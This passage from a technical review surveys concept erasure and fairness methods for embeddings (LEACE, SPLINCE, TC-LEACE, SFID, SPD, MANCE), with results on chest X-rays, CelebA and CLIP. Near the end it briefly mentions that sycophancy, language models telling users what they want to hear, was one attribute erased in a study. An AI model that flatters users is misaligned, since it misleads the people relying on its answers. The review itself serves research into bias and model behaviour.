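Conditional leakage can occur even when sex and job are independent. Suppose that half of the people are women, that half of each sex are nurses, and that the edited embedding is a single bit, which is 1 for women who aren't nurses and men who are, and 0 for everyone else. The bit is 1 for half of the women and half of the men, so no probe of any kind can learn a person's sex from it. But if someone also knows that the person is a nurse, 0 means a woman and 1 means a man.

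In this extreme case the bit is equally uninformative about the job, so nobody would use it as an embedding. A milder version can occur with LEACE, which removes one direction for two groups. If women and men differ along one direction among nurses and along another among other people, removing a single direction can't remove both differences, even when β is zero.

### Why SPLINCE does not escape

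SPLINCE, the eraser that Holstege and colleagues developed, might look like a solution because it protects the task explicitly. It looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings least while meeting two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}$$

SPLINCE removes the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the embedding and the task label. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the attribute's direction was (1, 0), and LEACE mapped (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). If the task's covariance points along (1, 1), SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which deletes (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

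The difference matters for a frozen language model. Holstege and colleagues measured how much a profession's stereotype and its factual gender (as in "waiter" and "waitress") affected whether Llama 2 7B continued a sentence with "he" or "she". One unit of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. One unit of factual gender multiplied them by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE preserved the factual information but exaggerated its effect. With Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures for factual gender were 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4, so SPLINCE weakened the effect, but less than LEACE did.

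SPLINCE doesn't avoid the conflict. It satisfies overall guardedness and keeps a linear task signal by design, so the proof rules out conditional guardedness when β isn't zero. Both maps above contain only x₂, so a retrained linear classifier gains little from SPLINCE. In the chest X-ray study, He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE for such classifiers.

### Erasing within each task label

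He and colleagues propose changing what the eraser removes. Their method, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), works in three steps:

1. Among the fitting examples with y = 1, compute the difference between the average embeddings with and without the attribute.
2. Do the same among the examples with y = 0.
3. Remove both directions, using LEACE's formula to keep the change as small as possible.

In the toy X-ray example, both differences are (0, 1), so TC-LEACE deletes the tube coordinate and leaves the pneumothorax coordinate unchanged. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled for both the task and the attribute, but the same linear map then applies to every new image without labels.

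Earlier methods have also conditioned on the task label. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) includes a version fitted only to examples with a positive task label. If that label were "nurse", this version would equalise the representations of female and male nurses but leave out everyone else. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate LEACE projection for each task label and uses the model's own prediction to choose between them.

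TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness on purpose. If ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of examples with the attribute among those with y = 1 and y = 0, the edited embedding e satisfies

$$\text{Cov}(e,z)=(\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\text{Cov}(e,y)$$

This is the covariance that the task label accounts for. An ordinary probe will still detect the attribute, so the edit will look like it failed.

### Chest tubes in X-rays

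He and colleagues tested these ideas on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, a hospital shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, but doesn't want to reveal who has had a chest tube, which is part of a patient's treatment history. Of the images, 1,253 show both a pneumothorax and a tube, 1,943 show only a pneumothorax, 170 show only a tube, and 15,871 show neither.

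The main tests used RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The researchers fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained attackers on the edited embeddings of a second set and tested on a third. Each attacker was the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network. The table shows AUCs:

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
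| Finding tubes within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Finding pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes both of the usual audits. One checks whether a linear probe does better than chance. On the fitting data, the probe's AUC was exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The other compares an attacker's AUC with the AUC achievable from the task label alone, called the imputation ceiling. An attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect the tubes with an AUC of 0.771.

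The attacker reached that 0.771 mainly because it is a neural network that reads nonlinear information, which neither eraser targets. It did about as well (0.767) against TC-LEACE, which removes the linear differences within each diagnosis, at least on its fitting data, so most of the 0.771 doesn't come from the conflict in the proof. The linear leakage that the proof predicts is much smaller. To isolate it, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the embeddings they released, so that the guarantees held there exactly. After LEACE, a logistic regression then reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483.

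The conflict is more visible in the damage to the task. LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUC by 0.176, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and an image without one. For telling a pneumothorax from a healthy lung without a tube, the linear classifier's AUC changed as follows:

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
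| Pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

As in the toy example, LEACE made the treated cases much harder to detect. Some of the original performance on these cases came from a shortcut, because a classifier can detect a treated pneumothorax by looking for the tube, which doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on the untreated cases, so it restored more than this shortcut. A neural network lost little performance with either method, 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE.

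An audit that doesn't account for the diagnosis would make TC-LEACE look like the leakier of the two erasers (0.857 against 0.804), although they leak about equally among patients with the same diagnosis.

DINOv2, a general image encoder, and BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, gave similar results. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear loss with each, but its conditional AUC was higher than LEACE's, by 0.025 with DINOv2 and 0.023 with BiomedCLIP.

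The study covers only one medical attribute and one diagnosis, and it depends heavily on the 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Each test set contained only 34 of these images, and TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its two directions in a 768-dimensional space from about 100 of these images. He and colleagues had also explored these images before settling on their hypotheses. They tested only linear erasers, so the results don't show how well a nonlinear eraser would work within each diagnosis.

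### Other audits that may pass wrongly

In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) removed age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings by subtracting the part that a linear regression on these attributes predicts. With one set of embeddings, the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. The method uses each patient's recorded attributes, including those of the test patients, so it also equalises the group averages in the test data, which made a linear probe almost certain to fail.

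When He and colleagues applied this method to the chest tubes, it increased the conditional leakage. A neural network's conditional AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. The method subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube from every image with a tube, and much of that difference comes from the disease. A treated pneumothorax therefore moves toward the healthy lungs while an untreated one does not move, which gives the attacker a new way to tell them apart. Sex and race are less correlated with most diseases, so the subtracted difference would contain less of the disease and the effect should be weaker.

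Eid and colleagues used a label-only audit for sex and race. They trained an encoder to recognise smiles in CelebA while hiding sex. Their attacker identified sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the smile label alone, so they concluded that the embedding reveals no more than the task prediction does. But an encoder with no privacy protection also passed the audit, with an attacker accuracy of 56.9%. The unprotected encoder in their test of race on FairFace passed too, with 17.2% accuracy for the attacker and 18.9% for the label-only guess.

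About 58% of CelebA's pictures show women, so guessing "female" for everyone would have matched the label-only figure. An attacker that does worse than a constant guess probably wasn't trained to maximise accuracy, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. The audit also doesn't match the eraser, because the eraser works within each task label while the attacker is applied to everyone together.

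### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

To see how the effects depend on how strongly two attributes are associated, He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of CelebA attributes in advance, with one attribute as the task and the other as the target of erasure. Eighty-five pairs had enough pictures for every combination of the two attributes. Their associations ranged from zero to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers tested each pair with four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE), using pictures of people they had set aside until the main experiment.

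After LEACE, the average conditional AUC was still between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder, and more than 90% of the original conditional leakage remained. An audit that used a neural network but not the task label would have found nearly all of this leakage. The AUC without the label was about 0.003 higher on average than the conditional AUC, and 0.008 to 0.010 higher in the most strongly associated third of pairs. For weakly associated attributes, using a nonlinear probe evidently matters much more than conditioning on the label.

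Erasure also reduced task performance only slightly. Across comparisons between people with and without the erased attribute, a linear classifier's AUC fell by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third where the attribute was most strongly associated with the task. Forecasts of these losses from the unedited embeddings were off by about 0.003 on average. The forecast was less accurate for the chest tubes, where the forecast loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128.

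TC-LEACE prevented about two thirds of this loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs and made almost no difference in the middle third. In the remaining third it was very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions instead of one. The results did not support the hypothesis that it would reduce the loss over all 85 pairs, because the p-values for the four encoders rose from between 0.014 and 0.039 to between 0.056 and 0.109 after correction for the study's twelve tests. As hypothesized, TC-LEACE did not noticeably increase conditional leakage, and its conditional AUC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than LEACE's.

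None of the pairs involved race, and "male" was the erased attribute in only two, where the tasks were bangs and a slightly open mouth. Both associations were weak (β of about −0.12 and −0.10), so the study provides little direct evidence about erasing sex.

### How much this matters for race and sex

A larger study of chest X-rays suggests that linear erasure of race or sex costs little when the association with the task is weak. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 images from a hospital in Boston. They removed each of 24 patient attributes from the embeddings of six models, one at a time, and measured how much worse a retrained linear classifier became at recognising ten findings, such as pneumonia:

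| Attribute | AUC for predicting it before removal | Average loss on the ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the attribute that was easiest to predict caused almost no loss. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding with and without the attribute, was a better guide to the losses and accounted for about half of their variation. A typical odds ratio was about 1.1 for sex and 1.3 for race. For chest tubes and pneumothorax, the counts in CANDID-PTX give an odds ratio of about 60, so that study is an extreme case.

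The linear removal reduced task performance only slightly, but it left information about sex and race in the representations. A neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

Tasks involving occupations will often fall between these extremes. The nurse example has a β of 0.2, close to the average of 0.23 in the most strongly associated third of CelebA pairs. If sex and occupation behave like those pairs, LEACE would lower a linear classifier's AUC for nurses by a few hundredths. TC-LEACE would recover more than half of that loss, but women and men would still get the label at different rates.

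## Whether removing an attribute makes decisions fairer

Hiding an attribute from a probe doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer, so researchers have to measure fairness separately. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early measure for image models, based on how much a model's answers reveal about the sex of the person in the picture.

### What labels and predictions reveal

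Wang and colleagues used COCO, where the model had to list the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where it had to name the activity. They define dataset leakage as the accuracy with which a classifier, called the attacker, predicts a person's sex from the correct labels alone. Model leakage is the accuracy of another attacker that sees the model's output scores instead. They used equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

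Random mistakes blur the pattern in the labels, so an inaccurate model should reveal less about sex than the correct labels do. To allow for this, they randomly flipped correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the model, and measured the leakage again. Bias amplification is the difference at the same level of accuracy a:

$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

where λ_M is model leakage and λ_D is dataset leakage. In the balanced versions of the data, each label occurs about equally often with women and men:

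| Training data | Correct labels | Labels with random mistakes | Model's scores | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the leakage from the labels, but amplification didn't fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on features that nobody labelled. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Since children appear more often with women, the model would then label too many women as cooking, even if the training data show equal numbers of men and women cooking.

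However, the comparison is biased towards finding amplification, because the attacker given the labels sees only yes or no for each object, while the attacker given the model's outputs sees continuous scores. A score of 0.4 for "handbag" may be too low to produce the label but still help the attacker guess that the person is a woman. So some of the measured amplification may never affect a decision.

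The amount of leakage limits how unequal the decisions can be, for the same reason that guardedness limits the parity gap of a classifier with two labels. If the best possible attacker has accuracy A, no label can have a parity gap above 2A − 1. At an accuracy of 70.5%, the limit is 41 percentage points, which is a very weak guarantee.

### Training against an adversary

To reduce leakage, Wang and colleagues trained the image model against a critic, a second network that tries to predict a person's sex g from the model's internal features h. The model p minimises

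$$L_p=\sum_i\big[L(p(X_i),Y_i)-\lambda\,L_c(c(h_i),g_i)\big]$$

The first term is the model's loss on its task. The second is the loss of the critic c, which the model is trained to increase, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Adversarial training worked best at the last convolutional layer. On COCO, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6, while the F1 score fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6, and the F1 score only from 40.1 to 37.9. Blacking out a box around each person reduced amplification less and lowered the F1 score far more, to 41.8 on COCO and 22.8 on imSitu. Adversarial training was also the only approach that consistently did better than adding random noise to the features.

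A critic's failure to predict an attribute during training is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. In the experiments with adversarially trained BERT, a new probe recovered gender almost perfectly. The decisions weren't fairer either. Ravfogel and colleagues report a true-positive-rate gap between women and men of 0.124 to 0.128 with adversarial training and 0.123 without it. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they trained new attackers on the finished models. But those attackers still predicted gender correctly 64.9% of the time on COCO, which allows a parity gap of up to 30 points on some label. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare the model's error rates for women and men.

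### Adding noise to the attribute

A more recent method hides the attribute with random noise. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, start from a frozen image encoder and proceed as follows:

1. Attach two adapters, which are small sets of trainable layers. One learns the task, such as recognising smiles, and the other learns the sensitive attribute.
2. Limit the length of the attribute embedding and add random noise to it.
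3. Join the noisy attribute embedding to the task embedding and pass both to the classifier.
4. During training, penalise similarity between the two embeddings, statistical dependence between the task embedding and the attribute, and the demographic parity gap in the predictions.

Tang and colleagues justify this by arguing that if an embedding is statistically independent of sex, so is every decision computed from it, which gives demographic parity. The argument is valid, but it requires complete independence, and it establishes only that both sexes receive each prediction at the same rate, so their error rates can still differ.

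They tested versions with and without the various parts on CelebA. The gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized odds gap averages the differences in true and false positive rates:

| Version | Smiling, by sex: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Big nose, by age: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.6% | 16.4 | 5.2 | 81.2% | 30.8 | 22.0 |
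| Parity penalty only | 91.4% | 11.1 | 1.4 | 80.7% | 22.2 | 9.9 |
| Both adapters and all penalties, no noise | 92.5% | 12.3 | 2.5 | 83.2% | 27.2 | 13.5 |
| Full method | 93.1% | 9.1 | 2.5 | 83.4% | 22.9 | 11.1 |

Most of the improvement in fairness comes from the parity penalty, which acts on the decisions themselves. For decisions about big noses, the penalty alone gave smaller gaps than the full method did. The other parts of the method mainly raised accuracy. These results therefore give little support to the idea that hiding the attribute is what makes the decisions fairer.

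They also don't show that the attribute was well hidden. For the smile classifier, an attacker recognised sex with 68.3% accuracy from the task embedding alone, but only 52.1% from the task and noisy embeddings together. The combination includes the task embedding, so an attacker that ignored the noisy half would also have reached 68.3%. Accuracy apparently fell because the noise made the attacker hard to train.

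The classifier's own answers support the same conclusion. With a parity gap of 9.1 points, guessing sex from its "smiling" label gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) of 54.6%, compared with the attacker's 51.7%. Guessing age from the "big nose" label gives 61.5%, compared with the attacker's 53.2%. If these figures describe the same trained models, a single yes-or-no answer revealed more about sex or age than the attacker could find in the whole embedding.

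Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also easily undo the noise, because the method draws new noise each time. Averaging k draws divides the variance of the noise by k. With 50 draws per picture, the attacker recognised sex with 92.5% accuracy.

In another test, the model had to recognise a person's sex, with age as the sensitive attribute. The full method was 97.7% accurate but reduced the parity gap only slightly, from 19.5 points with ordinary training to 18.2. The remaining gap is presumably there because the proportions of men and women differ between the younger and older people in the dataset, and a classifier this accurate has to reproduce most of that difference. The equalized odds gap fell from 3.1 to 0.9 points.

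### Less leakage without fairer decisions

SFID and SPD allow a more direct test of whether hiding sex makes decisions fairer, because Zhao and colleagues applied both to CLIP's ViT-B/32 version. SFID replaces selected coordinates, and SPD removes directions. The numbers after ± are standard deviations:

| Edit | Accuracy of a sex probe (FairFace) | Gap between women and men (FACET) | Occupation accuracy (FACET) |
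|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 52.2% |
| SFID | 94.0% | 10.15 ± 0.85 | 52.1% |
| SPD, five directions | 67.7% | 9.94 ± 0.76 | 51.3% |

The gap, which Zhao and colleagues call demographic parity, probably compares accuracy within each occupation. SPD lowered the probe's accuracy by 27 points and SFID lowered it by less than one, yet SFID reduced the gap by almost nine tenths as much as SPD did. The gaps after the two edits differed by 0.21, far less than either standard deviation. They were even closer with ResNet-50 (9.63 and 9.55) and XVLM (9.91 and 9.85).

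A likely reason is that a probe learns to use whatever remains after an edit, while CLIP's labels depend on fixed text embeddings. Ignoring differences in length, CLIP chooses between "nurse" and "doctor" by the sign of x·(t_nurse − t_doctor), where x is the image embedding and the t's are text embeddings. If women's and men's embeddings differ by δ on average, sex shifts this score by

$$\delta\cdot(t_{\text{nurse}}-t_{\text{doctor}})$$

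Suppose two coordinates encode sex equally well, so δ = (1, 1), and the text embeddings differ only in the first, by 0.1. Deleting the first coordinate removes the whole 0.1 shift, though a probe can still predict sex from the second. Deleting the second coordinate instead leaves the same amount of leakage but doesn't change the decisions.

The evidence from SFID and SPD is weakened because Zhao and colleagues ran the probes on FairFace but measured the decisions on FACET. The two datasets contain very different pictures, so SPD may have removed much less information about sex from the FACET embeddings than from the FairFace embeddings. Training a probe on the FACET embeddings would settle this. The current results provide no evidence that thorough erasure adds much, but they don't prove that it adds nothing.

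Research on text has the advantage of measuring both how well a probe predicts gender and the true-positive-rate gap on the same biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between the two is not clear-cut, but with the original BERT embeddings they fell together. Removing one INLP direction hardly affected the probe's accuracy and lowered the gap only from 0.145 to 0.137, while the edits that brought the probe close to chance lowered the gap to about 0.1.

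In BERT fine-tuned to predict occupations, erasing one direction hardly reduced the gap, and erasing 100 with R-LACE reduced it only slightly more, to 0.115 compared with 0.117. Ravfogel and colleagues also measured the correlation between the gap in each occupation and the share of women in it. Erasing one direction reduced this correlation from 0.81 to 0.68 for the original embeddings, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned ones. Perhaps fine-tuning had already built the stereotypes into the features for each occupation, so that erasing gender could no longer separate the two.

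Fairness on one task also doesn't guarantee fairness on another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) took representations trained to be fair for one task label and used them to predict other labels. When the new label was only weakly correlated with the original one, the parity gap could be larger than with an untreated representation. There would be no gap if the representations were fully independent of the attribute, so they must still have contained information about it. This matters for image embeddings because companies often reuse one set for many purposes.

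### An argument that removal is futile

Jones and Glocker argue that removing a sensitive attribute cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The full proof appears in an earlier paper by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They divide the content of a medical image into X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that the sensitive attribute causes. They call the data unbiased if X_A adds nothing to the prediction of the diagnosis Y once X_Z is known:

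$$P(Y\mid X_Z)=P(Y\mid X_Z,X_A)$$

The proof then runs as follows, with I standing for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

1. Ordinary training produces a representation that uses the features needed to predict the diagnosis and ignores the rest. This is an assumption.
2. A fair representation R is independent of the sensitive attribute, so it can use only X_Z.
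3. Removal is effective only if the ordinary representation would have contained the attribute.
4. By step 1, it contains the attribute only if X_A helps to predict the diagnosis. So the training data must be biased.
5. Removal is harmless only if R is as informative about the diagnosis in the test data as the whole image, which means that I(Y; R) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z).
6. Since R uses only X_Z, I(Y; R) can't exceed I(Y; X_Z). The last term in step 5 must therefore be zero, so the test data must be unbiased.
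7. If both datasets have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once. So removal can't be both effective and harmless.

Step 2 doesn't hold in general, because a representation can use X_A to cancel it. Suppose that a disease is equally common in two groups, and that a spot on the image has brightness 0 or 1 depending on the disease, plus 1 for everyone in the second group. Another part of the image shows the group. Subtracting the extra 1 for the second group gives the diagnosis exactly, and the result is independent of the group even though computing it requires X_A. This representation hides the group and preserves the diagnosis as well as an ordinary representation that keeps both numbers.

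The conclusion does follow from a stricter version of step 1, which assumes that ordinary training keeps only the minimum needed to predict the diagnosis. A harmless fair representation contains everything needed for that prediction, so the ordinary representation can be computed from it. If the fair representation is independent of the attribute, the ordinary one is too, so it had no information about the attribute to remove.

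CLIP doesn't satisfy the stricter assumption, because its embeddings contain far more than any single task needs. They include information about sex, for example, even when the task is to recognise hats. Erasing sex from such an embedding can be both effective and nearly harmless, as it was for the chest X-ray encoders whose diagnostic AUC fell by less than 0.001 after linear removal. The argument applies better to networks trained for one task. Even for these, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little training data might rely on irrelevant features, and that removal could then help.

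When the attribute helps to predict the label, hiding it usually lowers accuracy on data like the training data. Hiding it can raise accuracy only if the link between attribute and label weakens or disappears once the model is in use.

### When removal helped

Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs. They compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods on 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a sensitive attribute. To create bias, they altered the training data for one group by blurring the images of half of its ill patients, leaving half of them out, or mislabelling half of them as healthy. They then tested the models on unaltered data.

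When the training data had no added bias, the main adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group. It did the most damage where the attribute was hardest to read from the images. The proof doesn't predict this damage, since removing the attribute should neither help nor harm when the data is unbiased. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attribute that is harder to read is more entangled with signs of disease. They also used the same training settings for every dataset, so the pressure to hide the attribute may have been too strong where it was already hard to read.

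When bias was added to the data, removing the attribute helped the disadvantaged group if the bias came from blurred images and the attribute was easy to detect, as it is in chest X-rays. Only ill patients in that group had blurred images, so blur indicated both the illness and the group, and a model trained to hide the group probably also learned to ignore the blur. Removal helped little when the bias came from missing or mislabelled patients. Across all three kinds of bias, removal worked better the more easily a classifier could recognise the group, and it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups where recognition was difficult.

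These biases were artificial, and the researchers treated the original datasets as unbiased, which they may not be. In practice, engineers often don't know what kind of bias they have. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. If a disease is more common in one group for biological reasons, the difference will persist and a diagnostic model should probably use it. If the disease is more common in the data because of unequal access to healthcare, relying on the difference may be unfair. Both explanations can fit the same dataset, so someone who knows the subject has to choose between them before anyone can say whether removing the attribute made the decisions fairer.

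### Comparison with carefully tuned training

The benchmark in which Tan and colleagues compared fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary training is called NH-Fair, where NH stands for "no harm". They spent over 10,000 hours of GPU time on it. Four of its seven datasets contain pictures of people, two contain skin lesions, and one contains birds on misleading backgrounds. A method passes their no-harm test if its expected loss R is no higher than that of ordinary training in any group a:

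$$E\big[R(h(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]\ \le\ E\big[R(h_{\text{ordinary}}(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]$$

They chose the baseline carefully too, selecting the version of ordinary training that came closest to the best accuracy seen in each group. The table shows how some of the methods compared with it on the test data, as numbers of datasets:

| Method | Neither group lost | Only the better-off group lost | Both groups lost | Only the worse-off group lost |
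|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment trains on randomly altered images and has no fairness objective. FSCL pulls together the embeddings of people who share a task label but belong to different groups. LAFTR trains the representation against an adversary. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and GapReg penalises differences between the groups' predictions.

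LAFTR's results varied by dataset. On FACET, where the task was to detect whether a person's face is visible, it raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.7% and reduced the accuracy gap between women and men from 4.3 to 2.8 points. On skin lesions from HAM10000, it lowered the AUC for the worse-off age group from 84.7% to 81.7% and widened the gap between the age groups from 4.1 to 6.2 points.

RandAugment mostly improved the models for everyone, though usually only slightly, and only sometimes made them more equal. Accuracy on CelebA rose from 86.6% to 86.7%, while the AUC for the worse-off group on the skin images in Fitzpatrick17k rose from 88.4% to 90.2%. RandAugment improved the demographic parity score on five datasets, but the accuracy gap between the groups also grew on five datasets, by up to 0.9 points, because the better-off group gained more.

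Many differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but with only seven datasets a test can detect only large differences. The choice of optimizer and pretrained weights also affected accuracy and fairness, so comparing methods with the same fixed settings can favour one by accident.

The benchmark omits several linear erasers, including INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and SPD. It tests SFID and FairerCLIP only as edits to CLIP's zero-shot predictions, not with a classifier trained on the edited embeddings.

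### Levelling down

A gap between two groups also shrinks if the better-off group's results get worse and nobody's improve, which is called levelling down. Penalizing the gap encourages this, because it is easier to worsen good predictions than to improve poor ones.

Tan and colleagues used the skin lesion images in HAM10000 to test MCDP, a method that penalises differences between the predictions for younger and older patients. It raised the demographic parity score from 81.5 to 99.6, where 100 means no gap. The AUC for recognising malignant lesions fell from 84.7% to 80.3% in the worse-off age group and from about 88.8% to 83.4% in the other. The AUC gap between the groups shrank by about one point, but the model became worse at detecting skin cancer in both.

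Jones and colleagues think this is probably unacceptable in fields such as medical diagnosis. The objection is weaker for image search, where many pictures may fit "a person in a suit" equally well, so a page of results can be more balanced without being less relevant.

Edits to embeddings can have the same effect. When Tan and colleagues used CLIP to recognise wavy hair in CelebA, SFID raised the parity score between women and men from 81.3 to 93.2 and reduced the accuracy gap from 16.0 to 13.7 points. Accuracy fell, however, from 67.4% to 66.4% for the worse-off sex and from about 83.4% to 80.1% for the other, so SFID failed the no-harm test. When the task was to recognise race in FairFace, SFID lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 52.7% and widened the gap between women and men from 0.3 to 2.4 points. But on UTKFace, another face dataset, it raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 95.9% to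 96.0% and reduced the gap from 1.9 to 1.6 points.

SPD might also level down. With ViT-B/32, it lowered occupation accuracy on FACET by about one point. Zhao and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gap shrank because results improved for one sex or worsened for the other.

Unedited CLIP came close to giving everyone the same label on FACET's visible-face task. Its parity score was 98.9, but it was right only 33% of the time. About a third of the pictures show a visible face, so CLIP must have labeled nearly all of them "visible". SFID raised the parity score to 99.8 and left accuracy at 33%.

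## How the image task corresponds to concept erasure in language models

A linear eraser needs only a list of vectors and a label for each, so the same formulas work for representations of photographs and biographies. The results may still differ. A few experiments use the same erasers on both kinds of data, which helps to separate real differences between the two tasks from differences in researchers' methods.

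### Erasing a smile from pixels

R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues developed for text, also works on photographs without any neural network. They shrank CelebA faces to 50 × 50 grey pixels and treated each picture as a vector of 2,500 brightness values. They then erased six attributes, one at a time: glasses, smiles, moustaches, beards, baldness and hats. Each time, removing a single direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of always guessing the more common answer.

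A direction in this space is a picture, so the effect of erasing it is visible. If the erasure works, the removed direction has to be close to the difference between the group averages, such as the average smiling face minus the average unsmiling one. Erasing smiles blurred the area around the mouth, and erasing glasses gave every face something like dark glasses.

The odd second result probably occurs because a plain projection sets the component along the removed direction to zero. If black pixels have the value 0, a picture with a zero component is black around the eyes, so the projection moves every face toward dark glasses. An eraser that replaces the component with an average value, as LEACE and SPD do, would avoid this.

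None of the six attributes was race or sex, and Ravfogel and colleagues tried only linear classifiers on the pixels. The experiment confirms that the theorem about group averages holds for images, but it doesn't show how well an eraser prevents a neural network from predicting sex.

### Edits that follow the data

Many nonlinear erasers can move an embedding anywhere. *MANCE* restricts the movement. It assumes that the embeddings of natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, called a manifold, and that an edit does less damage if it stays near this surface. A photograph's embedding should then change only in ways in which the embeddings of similar photographs already differ. The method repeats four steps 60 times:

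1. Use a small neural network, retrained every eight rounds, to predict the attribute. For each embedding, find the direction of movement that would change the prediction fastest.
2. Find the embedding's nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along the neighbours' directions, with more weight on those with more variation. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
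4. Replace the embedding x with x − λ(x·u)u. The number λ is as large as possible, up to a cap of 64, without moving x more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. The second step handles cases like the earlier coordinate that was 0 for every man and −1 or 1 for every woman, where the groups have the same average but different variances.

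The researchers tested 39 text settings, pairing each of 13 language models with three attributes: gender in the Bias in Bios dataset, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of an answer. They also tested 80 image settings, using CLIP embeddings of CelebA images. They targeted each of CelebA's 40 attributes for erasure twice, once with the five least correlated attributes as controls and once with the five most correlated.

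They measured leakage as a new nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. Each method could lower accuracy on the controls by only a fixed amount. The table gives the average leakage with a limit of three points. The number of settings in which the method had an edit within the limit is in parentheses, and the averages cover only those settings:

| Eraser | Text | CelebA, least correlated controls | CelebA, most correlated controls |
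|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 (39 of 39) | 6.4 (40 of 40) | 6.2 (37 of 40) |
| Obliviator | 4.0 (39 of 39) | 0.0 (29 of 40) | 0.0 (15 of 40) |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 (37 of 39) | 0.0 (40 of 40) | 2.6 (34 of 40) |

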